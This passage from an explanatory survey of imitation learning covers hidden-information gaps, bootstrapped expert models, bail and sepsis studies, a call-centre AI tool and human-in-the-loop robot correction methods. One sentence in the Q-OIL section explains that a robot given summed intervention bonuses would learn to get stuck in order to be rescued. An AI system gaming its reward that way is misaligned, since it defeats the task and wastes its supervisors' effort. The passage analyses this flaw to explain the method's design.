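The policy given more information predicted the expert's actions better but drove worse on every measure, although the number of collisions varied widely. When de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the input in several simple control tasks and video games, policies trained to copy the expert either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as they did without it or failed completely.

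More recordings can help in principle if the agent sees everything the expert sees. Every run in which the driver brakes contains at least one frame that contradicts the light rule, so enough runs would rule it out. DAgger produces such contradictions much faster, for example when the network rolls towards a pedestrian with the light off and the expert says "brake".

As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues propose finding out which inputs actually cause the expert's actions. They train one network with random subsets of the inputs hidden and give it a list of which ones are hidden, so that it learns a policy for every possible set of causes. The agent can then run these policies and compare their total rewards, or ask the expert about the situations where the policies disagree most. Thirty inputs allow about a billion sets, so the agent estimates a separate score for each input instead of trying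 every set.

On two simple control tasks, tens of runs with a reward were enough to find the right inputs. Asking the expert about disagreements also worked there, and took far fewer questions than DAgger, which needed hundreds on one task and tens of thousands on the other. On the video games, only the reward helped. De Haan and colleagues think the questions failed there because agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for reward.

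The method also needs inputs that each describe one thing, such as the position of a ball. For images, a separate model must first extract these quantities, which lowers performance somewhat. All the tests used synthetic demonstrations, so nobody had yet shown that the method works for real driving.

### Two doors

So far, the agent could in principle have seen whatever the expert was responding to. Now suppose that one of two doors leads to a treasure worth 10 and the other to a tiger, with a penalty of 100. The expert knows which is which, but the agent doesn't. Before choosing, the agent can look (in the original puzzle, it listens for the tiger) for a penalty of 1, and in the simplest version this always gives the right answer. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to show how badly imitation can fail.

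The expert always walks straight to the treasure. In half the recordings it is behind the left door and in half behind the right, so a copier learns to pick a door at random. On average it earns

0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45

An agent that looks first earns 10 − 1 = 9 every time. But the demonstrations never show the expert looking, because the expert doesn't need to. The agent wouldn't learn to look from more recordings, which would only show that the expert goes left half the time.

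If a look gave the right answer only 90% of the time, an agent that looked once and then opened a door would lose 2 on average. It would do better to keep looking until one door was two votes ahead, which would gain it about 6 on average. The expert's behaviour gives no hint of this either.

The imitation gap is the difference between what the expert does and what the agent can reproduce. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) shows that a student who copies a teacher with extra information learns the teacher's average behavior across everything the student can't see. In a more practical example from Vuorio and colleagues, people picking fruit feel whether it is ripe and leave hard fruit on the branch. A robot without a sense of touch should turn a doubtful fruit to see its other side, but no human picker demonstrates that.

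DAgger doesn't close this gap. At the start, the expert will say "left" or "right" and never "look". If the agent happened to look, the expert's answers could teach it how to use what it saw, but not that looking was worthwhile. Asking helps when the agent's ordinary work reveals the hidden factor, such as the weight of a carton once the arm lifts it. If the expert is available in every case, the agent can ask which door they would take.

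If the agent receives an outcome signal, it can discover for itself that looking is worthwhile. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* combines imitation with reward. It trains an auxiliary policy to imitate the teacher using only what the student can see. Where this policy confidently reproduces the teacher's action, the student mostly imitates, and elsewhere it relies more on reward. In the door example, the student would copy the expert's walk to the doors and learn from rewards what to do once there, but it would probably open the tiger's door several times while learning.

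### When hidden information does no harm

Hidden information doesn't always prevent imitation. Zhang and colleagues give a condition based on a causal diagram, which has an arrow from each cause to each of its effects. They first remove the arrows that lead out of the expert's action, so that only the reasons for the action remain. The agent can match the expert's results if it can see a set of quantities that, once known, leave no connection between the action and the outcome in this reduced diagram. It does so by taking each action as often as the expert does for the same values of those quantities. The set may have to exclude some of what the agent sees.

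If there is no such set, no policy learned from the recordings will match the expert in every environment that fits the diagram. Even then, the particular numbers in the recordings sometimes make imitation possible, and the paper gives a procedure for finding those cases.

Their main example uses drone recordings of highway traffic. The recordings contain the speeds and positions of the cars but not the tail light of the car in front, which the driver also reacts to. In a simplified version where every quantity has two values, the driver always makes the right choice, but the copy is right only half the time. The condition fails because the tail light influences both the driver's action and the result. If it influenced only the driver's action, the copy would do as well as the driver.

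An operator at the warehouse bin might clamp 30% of the cartons that look dry from above. If the operator clamps the ones with wet bases, an arm that clamps a random 30% will drop some wet cartons and waste time clamping dry ones. If the operator instead clamps whenever the joystick is in their left hand, which has nothing to do with the cartons, the arm can clamp a random 30% and get the same results. The recordings could look the same in both cases, so someone has to know from other sources which diagram is right.

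### Inferring what the expert wanted

Vuorio and colleagues offer a way for the agent to handle the two doors without meeting real tigers. The agent first infers from the recordings what the expert was trying to achieve, taking into account that the expert knew which door was which. The recordings don't show the penalty for looking, which could even be a disaster that the expert took care to avoid. The designers therefore supply a probability distribution for that penalty. The agent then practises in a simulator, where the treasure is sometimes behind one door and sometimes the other, and works out the best policy for someone who doesn't know which.

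The designers' estimate can be rough in this example. If the agent has to open a door, looking is better than guessing as long as the penalty for looking is less than 55, the difference between 10 and −45. When the expert has no relevant advantage, the same method leads the agent to do what the expert did.

A simulator is a lot to require, though. Before a robot arm could be prepared for wet cartons, someone would have to suspect that wet bases were a problem and then simulate them. The method also assumes that the experts act optimally given what they know, and that the designers have chosen features that can express what the experts want.

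### Information the expert has and noise nobody sees

*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) distinguishes hidden factors that the expert sees from noise that the expert doesn't see. In its example, an airline's experts set profit margins based on seasons and events, which the records leave out. Ticket prices also shift with operating costs, which neither the agent nor the experts know. The agent should recover as much as it can about the seasons and events, and ignore the effect of the operating costs.

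Noise is harmful if it lasts for a while. Suppose a worn joystick drifts to the left for a second or two at a time. The drift pushes the arm to the left of its target and adds a leftward pull to the recorded movements, so being too far left goes together with moving left. An agent that copies these recordings may learn to correct its position too weakly, or even in the wrong direction.

The method uses the fact that such a drift ends. If drift at one moment tells you nothing about drift k steps later, then the history up to k steps ago is unrelated to the present drift, but it still helps to predict where the arm is now. Statisticians call a quantity with these properties an instrument. The agent looks for a policy that satisfies

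E[recorded action − policy's action | history up to k steps ago] = 0

The differences between the recordings and the policy should average to zero, whatever happened before the current drift. The policy itself uses the full history, which can still contain clues about what the expert saw. For instance, a run of high fares may indicate a holiday season.

In simulations of pricing and robot movement, this method worked better than earlier ones. It requires that the noise be added to the expert's action and that k, or at least an upper limit for it, be known. The longer the drift can last, the less well the older history predicts the present, and the harder the policy is to learn.

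Even a perfect result is only the average of what the expert would do, given the history. The average is a sensible aim for a ticket price, but if half the drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, for reasons the agent can't see, the average action is to drive into the obstacle.

### Recordings, questions or an outcome signal

Which remedy is worth paying for depends on the cause of the failure:

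| Why the copy does badly | More recordings of the same kind | Questions about the agent's own situations | Outcome signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small errors lead it into unfamiliar situations | Often enough, but not in the worst cases with continuous movements | Help most if mistakes are easy to undo | Helps if the agent can afford to fail |
| The expert makes random slips | Impractical for long tasks | Help | Helps |
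| It has learned an effect of the expert's action as the cause | Sometimes enough, in large numbers | Usually help | Helps, sometimes after only tens of runs |
| The expert uses hidden information that affects the outcome | No help | Help only if the agent's own observations reveal the hidden factor | Needed, unless designers can supply the missing knowledge |
| The expert's decisions are poor | No help | No help | Needed |

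A team may not know which row applies. *A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation* (2026) used DAgger to find out. On two animal-tracking tasks, the cloned model had 0% accuracy. The study added 50 runs per task, in which the model took 90% of the actions and a program with the right answers took the rest. Accuracy stayed at 0%, and the paper concludes that the model failed because the tasks were too difficult for it rather than because errors accumulated. That is plausible, although 50 runs is not many for a model that had never completed either task correctly.

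Hidden information is easier to test for when the expert is nearby. A warehouse could show its operators only the overhead image of each carton and ask which grip they would use. If they choose a different grip when they stand beside the bin, and that grip drops fewer cartons, they are relying on something the camera doesn't show.

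## Records of expert decisions

In 1923 Henry Wallace suggested using linear models to work out what a corn judge had in mind. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, cites him as a forerunner of judgmental bootstrapping. In this method, a researcher records an expert's judgments on many cases, fits a weighted sum of the facts of each case to those judgments, and then uses the sum in place of the expert. This is behaviour cloning with a very simple policy. Although the fitting uses no data on outcomes, the model often predicts them better than the expert does.

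### Why a copy can beat the original

*Man versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) compared 29 clinical psychologists with statistical models of their own judgments. Each psychologist rated the same 861 psychiatric patients, all with a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis, using only the patients' scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire. Goldberg modelled each psychologist by fitting a weighted sum of the 11 scores to that psychologist's ratings. For 25 of the 29, the model matched the diagnoses better than the psychologist did.

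The average correlation with the diagnosis rose only slightly, from 0.28 to 0.31, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect prediction. But the gain didn't depend on having hundreds of examples. When Goldberg fitted each model to a tenth of the patients and tested it on the others, the model was still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

His explanation is that people are inconsistent. Boredom, fatigue, illness and distraction make a clinician rate the same scores differently on different days, and these variations have nothing to do with the patient. Suppose a clinician's ratings would have a correlation of 0.50 with the outcome if they were perfectly consistent, but random variation makes up 36% of their spread. The correlation then falls to

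0.50 × √(1 − 0.36) = 0.40

A weighted sum always gives the same answer for the same scores, so it can recover most of the lost 0.10. This works because the weighted sum predicts the clinician's average rating. An agent that reproduced the full range of the clinician's ratings, including lapses, would gain nothing.

The model also loses something. A clinician may notice a pattern that no weighted sum can express, and the model discards it along with the lapses. Goldberg worked out the balance from an equation for a judge's accuracy that other psychologists had published in 1964:

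gain = G × Re × (1 − Rs) − C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

Re measures how well the best weighted sum of the facts predicts the outcome, and Rs measures how well a second weighted sum predicts the judge's decisions. G is the correlation between the two sums, so it is high when the judge weights the facts much as the best sum does. C is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. If C is positive, the judge's departures from the second sum tend to be in the right direction.

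For Goldberg's typical psychologist, consistency added 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.23 = 0.07, and the lost patterns subtracted 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64 = 0.05. The difference is close to the gain of 0.03 that Goldberg observed. The departures therefore contained some knowledge but more noise.

Averaging several people's judgments also removes noise. The average rating of all 29 psychologists had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnosis, better than the typical model. A model of that average did slightly worse, at 0.33, because little noise remained for it to remove. But averaging requires all 29 people to judge every case, whereas a model needs their judgments only once.

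Neither method removes a mistake that the judges share. Goldberg quotes a 1965 book in which Cronbach and Gleser say that if judges have common misconceptions about what a piece of information is worth, the model will weight it wrongly too. If every operator in a warehouse believes that heavy cartons are sturdy, a model copied from their decisions will treat heavy cartons as sturdy every time, without the occasional lapse that might lead an operator to handle one gently.

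### What the expert contributes

The success of these models seemed to show that experts follow good principles and apply them unreliably. Dawes and his colleague Corrigan checked this by giving the facts random weights. They fixed only the direction of each fact, so that better test scores always counted in an applicant's favour. The table gives average correlations with the outcome:

| What people predicted | Judge | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Best weights in hindsight |
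|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Student grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Later staff ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Values of shapes in a laboratory task | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Random weights did about as well as the weights taken from the judges, and equal weights did better in every row. So the models' performance depended little on the judges' sense of how much each fact matters. Weighted sums of the same facts usually agree closely even when the weights differ. If two facts are unrelated, a total that counts the first double has a correlation of 0.80 with a total that counts the second double.

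The fourth row comes from Dawes's 1971 study of graduate admissions. Staff at the University of Oregon rated 111 psychology graduate students some years after admission. Test scores, earlier grades and the selectivity of the student's previous university, weighted equally, predicted these ratings far better than the admissions committee had. The committee's 0.19 is shaky because its rating scale had changed over the years and only 23 students could be included.

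Dawes concludes that people are good at knowing what information to look for but bad at combining it. In a study by Einhorn that he describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, recording several features of each biopsy and then rating the overall severity. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients survived, but the features did when Einhorn combined them statistically. An agent could therefore have learned to predict survival from the features the doctors recorded, but not by copying their overall ratings.

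The details of the model also matter. In a 1976 study by Libby, 43 bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time on average, against 72% for models of the officers, and Libby took this as a case where the models failed. Goldberg then rescaled some skewed financial ratios before fitting the models, and 72% of the models were more accurate than the officers they were based on. Dawes added that the ratio of assets to liabilities alone correctly predicted the outcome for 80% of the firms.

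### How large the gain is

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined results from 259 tasks in 78 papers, covering almost 320,000 judgments. The average correlation with the outcome was 0.55 for the judges and 0.64 for models of those judges. Karelaia and Hogarth calculated the 0.64 from the published statistics, without testing the models on new cases, so it may be somewhat too high.

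The advantage was smaller when people had experience or a chance to learn the task, and when they had to find the relevant facts themselves instead of getting them from the experimenter. C averaged 0.17 in tasks with experts and 0.03 with novices, and it averaged 0.13 when people had to find the facts themselves and 0.03 when they were given them. Some of those experts were probably using information the researchers had not recorded, although a pattern too complicated for a weighted sum would have the same effect.

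Most of these tasks took place in laboratories, and many gave people feedback on their accuracy. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) excludes studies with feedback and covers 52 tasks that resembled real decisions. Models beat the people in 42 of them. The average gain in correlation was 0.12 over novices but only 0.03 over experts, and the 95% interval for experts ran from −0.07 to 0.10. The gain was zero for weather forecasts. Correcting a subset of the data for measurement error raised the overall estimate from 0.07 to 0.23, so the estimated benefit depends a good deal on the statistical method.

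These figures suggest that a simple copy of a skilled operator may be about as accurate as the operator on the facts that both can see, and it doesn't get tired. The studies provide much less evidence about an operator who can learn more by walking round the carton, because most of them gave the person and the model the same list of facts. They also measured only prediction, not the rest of the job, and a correlation doesn't show whether one kind of mistake does far more damage than another.

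### Outcomes seen only for some cases

Another gap in the Oregon study is that nobody could rate the graduate work of applicants the committee had rejected. Courts have the same problem on a larger scale. A judge deciding on bail must predict whether a defendant will return for trial or commit a crime in the meantime, but the court can observe this only for the defendants it releases. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, treat it as the main obstacle to comparing judges with an algorithm.

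A record of expert decisions can easily mislead an agent about its own skill. Suppose 100 cartons look dry from above, but 20 of them have wet bases. Suction holds 95% of the dry cartons and 30% of the wet ones. The operator notices 15 of the wet cartons and clamps them. The log then shows that suction was used on 85 cartons and held about 77.5 of them, a success rate of 91%. If suction had been used on all 100, it would have held 82. An agent that learned from the log would overrate suction by nine points because the operator had been preventing its failures.

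Kleinberg and colleagues used records of more than 750,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained an algorithm on released defendants to predict who would fail to appear in court, the risk New York law required judges to consider. In one simulation, using the algorithm to decide whom to jail reduced failures to appear by up to 24.7% with the same number of people jailed. Alternatively, it could reduce the number jailed by up to 41.9% with no increase in failures to appear.

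Those figures require an estimate of what jailed defendants would have done if released, which is based on released defendants with similar records. If judges jailed people for good reasons that the records omit, this estimate is too optimistic.

A second comparison relies less on such guesses, because courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random and some judges were more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The algorithm chooses ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. The outcomes of the other 80 are known, because they were all in fact released. If fewer of them fail to appear in court than of the strict judge's 80, the algorithm has chosen the extra ten better than the strict judge did. This comparison also favoured the algorithm. However, it can only test decisions to jail more people, not decisions to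 release someone whom even the lenient judge jailed.

In the study's version of bootstrapping, a model trained to predict the judges' release decisions made better decisions than the judges themselves. Judges see things the model does not, such as how a defendant behaves in the courtroom, but on average this extra information seems to have made their predictions worse.

Even when experts do worse than an algorithm on average, some of them may do better. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. A judge who releases more people than the algorithm recommends may simply accept more risk, so they compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate to test how well the judge chose whom to release. When overriding the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have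 done, and most of their overrides were no better than random choices. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. An agent therefore needs a separate record for each person, because deferring to every override would lead to more mistakes and ignoring every override would lose the benefit of the better judges' decisions.

Bail records cannot show that a judge's decision was wrong all things considered, because they contain the decision and sometimes the outcome, but not what the judge was trying to achieve. A judge may release a defendant who is slightly more likely to miss court so that the defendant doesn't lose a job or leave a child without a parent.

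### A test for knowledge the algorithm lacks

Comparing accuracy doesn't settle whether a person has extra information. The simulated physician who was nearly always wrong had plenty of it. Alur and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, proposed a direct test, which asks whether the human's choice still predicts the outcome among cases that look the same to the algorithm. In symbols, the hypothesis they try to reject is

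outcome ⟂ human's choice | what the algorithm sees

where ⟂ means "is unrelated to" and the bar means "given".

The test pairs cases whose recorded facts are the same or nearly the same. For each pair, it tosses a coin and, on heads, swaps the two human decisions. If the human had no extra information, the swapped decisions should fit the outcomes about as well as the real ones. A computer repeats the coin tosses, say, 999 times and counts the mistakes each time. If the real decisions contain fewer mistakes than nearly all the swapped versions, the human probably knew something that the records don't include.

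Suppose that in each of ten pairs of identical-looking cartons, the operator clamped one and let the arm use suction on the other, and that one carton in each pair turned out to have a wet base. The probability that the operator would clamp the wet carton in all ten pairs by luck is 1 in 1,024. Pairs in which the operator treated both cartons alike add no information to the test.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to doctors' decisions about whether to admit emergency patients with acute bleeding in the stomach or intestines. A standard checklist, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, estimates these patients' risk from nine facts such as blood pressure and haemoglobin. The score was arguably more accurate than the doctors, but among patients with matching facts, the doctors' decisions still predicted who would do badly. A hospital that replaced the doctors with the score would therefore have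 lost useful information.

In a follow-up, *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024), Alur, Raghavan and Shah turned the test into a method for combining human and algorithmic predictions. They grouped cases that no algorithm in a given class could tell apart, then checked in each group whether the human's judgment improved the prediction. On a task with chest X-rays, algorithms often outperformed the radiologists overall, but the radiologists' judgments could improve the predictions for nearly 30% of patients. The method identifies these patients in advance, so an agent could ask radiologists for help with only those patients.

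A positive result can appear even when the human knew nothing beyond the recorded facts. If the paired cases differ slightly, the human may be responding to a recorded difference that the matching ignored. Close matches become rare when dozens of facts are recorded. The human's decision may also affect the outcome. If admitted patients receive closer monitoring, the hospital will detect more of their complications, and admission will predict complications for that reason alone.

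A negative result is also limited, because the version that counts mistakes looks only for unusually good decisions. A person whose hidden information consistently misleads them would make more mistakes than the shuffled versions, so an agent that wants to exploit such errors should check the high-mistake end of the ranking too. The test also doesn't identify what the person knows, which an engineer would want to find out when deciding whether to install a second camera.

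### Learning treatment from doctors' records

Choosing an action that will improve an outcome is harder than predicting the outcome. Komorowski and colleagues (2018) tried to choose treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician Learns Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care*. Doctors treat the low blood pressure that sepsis causes with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, but they disagree about how much of each to give.

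The AI Clinician learned from about 17,000 intensive-care admissions and was tested on the records of about 79,000 others. It divided each stay into four-hour steps and used 48 measurements to assign the patient to one of 750 states at each step. It could choose among 25 combinations of five fluid doses and five vasopressor doses. The reward was positive if the patient survived and negative if not. Unlike behaviour cloning, it could therefore prefer a treatment that doctors rarely chose if patients in the same state had done well on it.

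The system recommended less fluid and more frequent vasopressors than the doctors gave. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched its recommendations, but hidden reasons for the doctors' choices could produce this pattern even if the recommendations don't save lives.

In an invented example, 100 patients have the same recorded state, but half are sicker than the measurements show. Doctors can tell which ones from their skin and their confusion. A drug lowers the risk of death from 40% to 30% for the sicker patients and from 10% to 5% for the others. Doctors give it to 40 of the 50 sicker patients and to 10 of the other 50.

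| | Patients | Expected deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received the drug | 50 | 40 × 0.30 + 10 × 0.05 = 12.5 | 25% |
| Did not receive it | 50 | 10 × 0.40 + 40 × 0.10 = 8 | 16% |

The drug helps everyone, but an agent that learned from these records would avoid it. More records would make the agent more confident in the wrong answer. The agent can also overrate an aggressive treatment if doctors withhold it from patients too frail to survive it.

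In *Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Gottesman and colleagues (2019) first ask whether any such system has access to everything that influenced the doctors' decisions, and then how many patients the evaluation effectively depends on. The usual methods for estimating how a new policy would have performed give most weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy recommends. Over 72 hours there are 18 four-hour steps. If doctors have an independent 80% chance of agreeing with the policy at each step, only about 2% of patients receive the recommended treatment throughout. At 50% agreement, the figure is about one in 262,000, and neither database has nearly that many patients.

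Mortality may also have been lower among patients with matching doses because they were less ill. Mildly ill patients need little treatment, so doctors and almost any cautious policy will agree about them. Disagreements over dose can be larger when patients are very ill and more likely to die. Jeter and colleagues (2019) questioned whether the AI Clinician had learned an optimal strategy. The four-hour steps are one reason for doubt, because a patient's blood pressure can collapse, and a doctor can respond, in much less than four hours.

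Festor and colleagues (2022) later examined the system's safety. They defined four situations in which a particular dose would clearly be hazardous, such as withholding vasopressors from a patient with very low blood pressure. The AI Clinician recommended fewer hazardous doses than the doctors had given in three of the situations, with no significant difference in the fourth. Penalizing hazardous doses in the reward made it safer still. This is evidence that the policy avoids some obvious mistakes, but not that patients would live longer. Researchers can't establish that from records alone unless the records contain every reason behind the doctors' choices. A randomized trial of the recommendations would not need those reasons.

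### Copying the best workers in a call centre

A company can also train a tool on its experts' work and give it to its other workers. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) describes a software firm that gave its customer-support workers a tool, built on a large language model, that suggested replies during text chats. The training data consisted of past conversations, each labelled with its outcome and whether the worker was a top performer. The tool therefore learned from selected examples, whereas plain behaviour cloning does no such selection. Workers could use, edit or ignore its suggestions.

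The firm introduced the tool gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, which let the researchers compare, among more than 5,000 workers, those who had just received it with those still waiting. In the 2023 version of the study, problems solved per hour rose by 14% on average, by 34% for novices and less skilled workers, and hardly at all for the most experienced and skilled. In the version published in 2025, the average rise was 15%, and the best workers became slightly faster while the quality of their work fell slightly.

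Workers with two months' experience and the tool performed as well as workers with more than six months' experience and no tool. Less skilled workers also came to word their messages more like the top performers did. When the tool went down, workers who had used it for some time still did better than before they had it, which suggests that they had learned from its recommendations rather than just pasting them in.

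The tool offered the best workers a version of what they already did. If they sometimes accepted a suggestion that was worse than their own reply, a small decline in quality would be expected. The tool should have deferred to these workers more often by making fewer suggestions while they typed.

The larger risk comes later, if the skilled people the tool depends on for good answers to new problems begin to accept its suggestions. Their conversations will then increasingly contain the tool's own earlier output, and the next version will have fewer new solutions to learn from. They may also have less incentive to find new solutions, because the firm spreads their methods to colleagues without paying them for it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise this concern about incentives, but their data cover too short a period to show whether the supply of new answers declined.

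The gradual rollout makes the average effect fairly credible, although the firm did not randomize who received the tool when. If managers gave it first to teams that were about to improve anyway, the estimate would be too high. The comparison also can't separate the value of copying top performers from the value of having any competent language model. To test this, the firm would have had to give some workers a tool trained on everyone's conversations and others a tool trained only on top performers' conversations.

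## Experiments with robots and human operators

Most of the experts in those records worked without a learning agent beside them. In a robot experiment, the agent learns while a person supervises it, so each correction changes what the robot does next and therefore what the person has to correct later.

### From copying a takeover to judging it

Suppose a robot arm is pushing a peg against a board, just beside the hole. The operator takes over, lifts the peg, circles a little and inserts it after 60 steps, though 20 would have been enough. Robot researchers have developed several ways to update the robot's policy after a takeover like this.

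In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) gave the operator full control during a takeover because they thought that DAgger's way of asking for labels could be unsafe on a real machine, and that people probably give worse labels when the controls seem to lag. Their system adds the operator's actions to the demonstrations and retrains the policy by behaviour cloning. It also learns a threshold for the policy's uncertainty, which helps predict where the finished policy will perform badly. HG-DAgger did better than DAgger and behaviour cloning on a simulated and a real driving task. In the peg example, however, the arm would learn the whole 60-step route, including the circling.

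*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses the operator's decision to step in as a training signal. The start of a takeover counts as a negative reward, and the policy learns through reinforcement learning to avoid whatever led up to it. If the penalty is 1 and shrinks by 1% for each step further back, a movement ten steps before the takeover still receives a reward of about −0.90. The operator only has to notice trouble, not be good at inserting pegs, so the robot can end up better than the operator. But the method can't distinguish an operator who is satisfied from one who has stopped watching, because neither steps in.

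HIL-SERL, the system in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), adds an outcome signal. Experiments of this kind usually get it from a small image classifier that gives a reward of 1 when the task is done and 0 otherwise. As Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe it in *UniIntervene++*, HIL-SERL stores each correction both with the demonstrations and with the robot's other experience, and trains on a mixture of the two. From these data it estimates the value of each action in each situation by moving the estimate towards

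reward + 0.99 × value of the next action

where 0.99 is a typical discount for delay. The policy then shifts towards actions with high values. The operator's first movement with the peg, 60 steps from success, is worth about 0.99^60 = 0.55. A direct insertion is worth about 0.99^20 = 0.82, so once the robot has come across the direct route, it will prefer it. The correction shows the robot one way to reach the reward, and the robot is free to find a better one.

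### What eight operators did

These methods make different assumptions about when people step in and how well they act. Teegavarapu and colleagues tested the assumptions with eight participants, all familiar with controlling robots remotely. Each participant supervised a simulated arm as it trained with HIL-SERL on three tasks from Robomimic, a standard test set. Participants watched two camera views and steered with a SpaceMouse, a kind of joystick. They could move, open and close the gripper, but not turn it. The 24 runs produced about 2,000 attempts and 200,000 recorded steps, roughly 40,000 of them under human control.

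The team trained a reference policy for each task until it stopped improving, then judged the corrections by that policy's value estimates. When the only reward comes at the end, the value of a situation roughly measures how many steps remain. With a discount of 0.99, a situation with a value of 0.82 is about 20 steps from success.

If people reacted to single bad moves, the robot's actions should have been unusually poor at the moments of takeover. They were about as good as at other times. What set those moments apart was the recent trend, because the value of the situation had levelled off or fallen over the preceding steps. The team checked this by predicting human interventions in data they had kept aside:

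| Basis for predicting an intervention | Interventions it caught | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of recent progress | 61% | 17.5% |
| A single poor action | 45% | 11% |
| Chance, at the true rate of interventions | 8% | 8% |

Recent progress is clearly the better clue, but about five in six of its alarms were false, so most of what prompts a person to step in remains unexplained. The fitted rule also isn't triggered by a standstill, only by a drop in value of more than 0.158 within nine steps. Starting from 0.80, a drop that size means going from about 22 steps away from success to about 44, which seems more like a dropped object than a hesitation.

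For a method like RLIF, this means that the last movement before a takeover often did not cause the problem. Reinforcement learning passes the penalty back to earlier steps, but it takes many examples to identify which of them did.

The corrections were mediocre. Teegavarapu and colleagues scored each action by dividing the number of steps to success after it by the number after the best available action, so a perfect score is 1. Human demonstrations averaged 1.91 and corrections 3.16. In 83% of takeovers, the person made slower progress than the reference policy would have, and in 30% they left the robot further from the goal than when they took over. The human's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant, compared with the 50% expected from choosing between the two at random.

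People also steered the robot towards their own strategies. Where they had intervened, the robot's final policy tended to prefer other actions, whose reference values were at least as high. Yet the humans and the final policies both succeeded about 70% to 80% of the time. Teegavarapu and colleagues think the two had often settled on different solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right. A supervisor can't see which solution the robot is developing, and a robot that copies a grasp from the left while learning one from the right may end up with a poor mixture of both.

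### A bonus for trying what the human tried

The remedy, Q-OIL, treats a correction as a hint about where to explore. It keeps two value estimates and moves them towards different targets:

task value: reward + 0.99 × next task value

optimistic value: reward + b + 0.99 × next task value

The bonus b is a small positive number on steps under human control and 0 on all others. The policy favours actions with a high optimistic value, so it is more likely to act as the human did, without treating the human's actions as correct. It also imitates the corrections directly, but with a low weight.

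Both formulas use the task value for the next step, which keeps the bonuses from adding up over a takeover. If b is 0.025, as in most of the experiments, and a takeover lasts 40 steps, the bonuses in a single estimate would add up to about 0.83 after discounting, nearly as much as the reward of 1 for finishing the task. The value of the situation just before the takeover would include those bonuses, so the robot would learn to get stuck in order to be rescued. With two estimates, the bonus adds 0.025 to the value of the human's own actions and nothing to the steps that led to the takeover. In a toy example on a 20-by-20 grid, the version with one estimate overrated every square it had visited and never reached the goal. In the simulated robot tasks, Q-OIL worked about equally well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while the version with one estimate got worse as the bonus grew.

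The bonus is meant to fade as interventions become rarer, but it fades slowly because the robot trains on all its past experience. If a person controls 20% of the first 5,000 steps and none of the next 5,000, 10% of the training examples still carry the bonus at the end.

In a further experiment, four participants supervised six methods on two simulated tasks, for a total of 48 runs. Q-OIL performed best and needed the fewest interventions. HG-DAgger learned something but relied too heavily on the corrections, and HIL-SERL and RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 or 12,000 steps allowed. On three tasks with a real arm and a single supervisor, Q-OIL's success rate was 10 to 50 percentage points higher than the other methods', and it required almost 30% less human effort.

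The cleanest test of the bonus used a two-armed robot with a pretrained vision-language-action model. Here the comparison method was identical to Q-OIL except that b was 0:

| Task | Success without bonus | Success with bonus | Human control without bonus | Human control with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | 0% of 30 attempts | 50% of 30 | 25.2% of steps | 18.1% |
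| Pour coffee beans from a test tube | 30% of 10 attempts | 70% of 10 | 23.8% | 10.7% |

The difference in the second row could easily be due to chance. The difference in the first row is too large for that, but it seems to rest on one training run per method. The 30 attempts therefore show how good two particular policies were, but not how reliably the bonus helps.

Teegavarapu and colleagues also varied the skill of simulated operators. When the operator never failed, most methods did well and HG-DAgger was competitive. Q-OIL's lead was largest with the weakest operators, who succeeded about half the time. This fits the theory that copying is a good choice when the expert is skilled and the agent sees what the expert sees.

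### Taking over a whole body

An operator with a joystick can take control of a gripper almost at once, but an operator taking over a humanoid robot first has to get into position. In *ROVE* (2026), from the robot maker XPENG and several universities, a supervisor pauses the robot when it seems about to fail. A second person, wearing a virtual-reality headset and motion-capture equipment, matches their body and hands to the robot's posture as closely as they can, and the supervisor then hands them control. Even skilled operators begin by hesitating, pulling the hand back or getting used to the robot's position, with no sense of touch to guide them.

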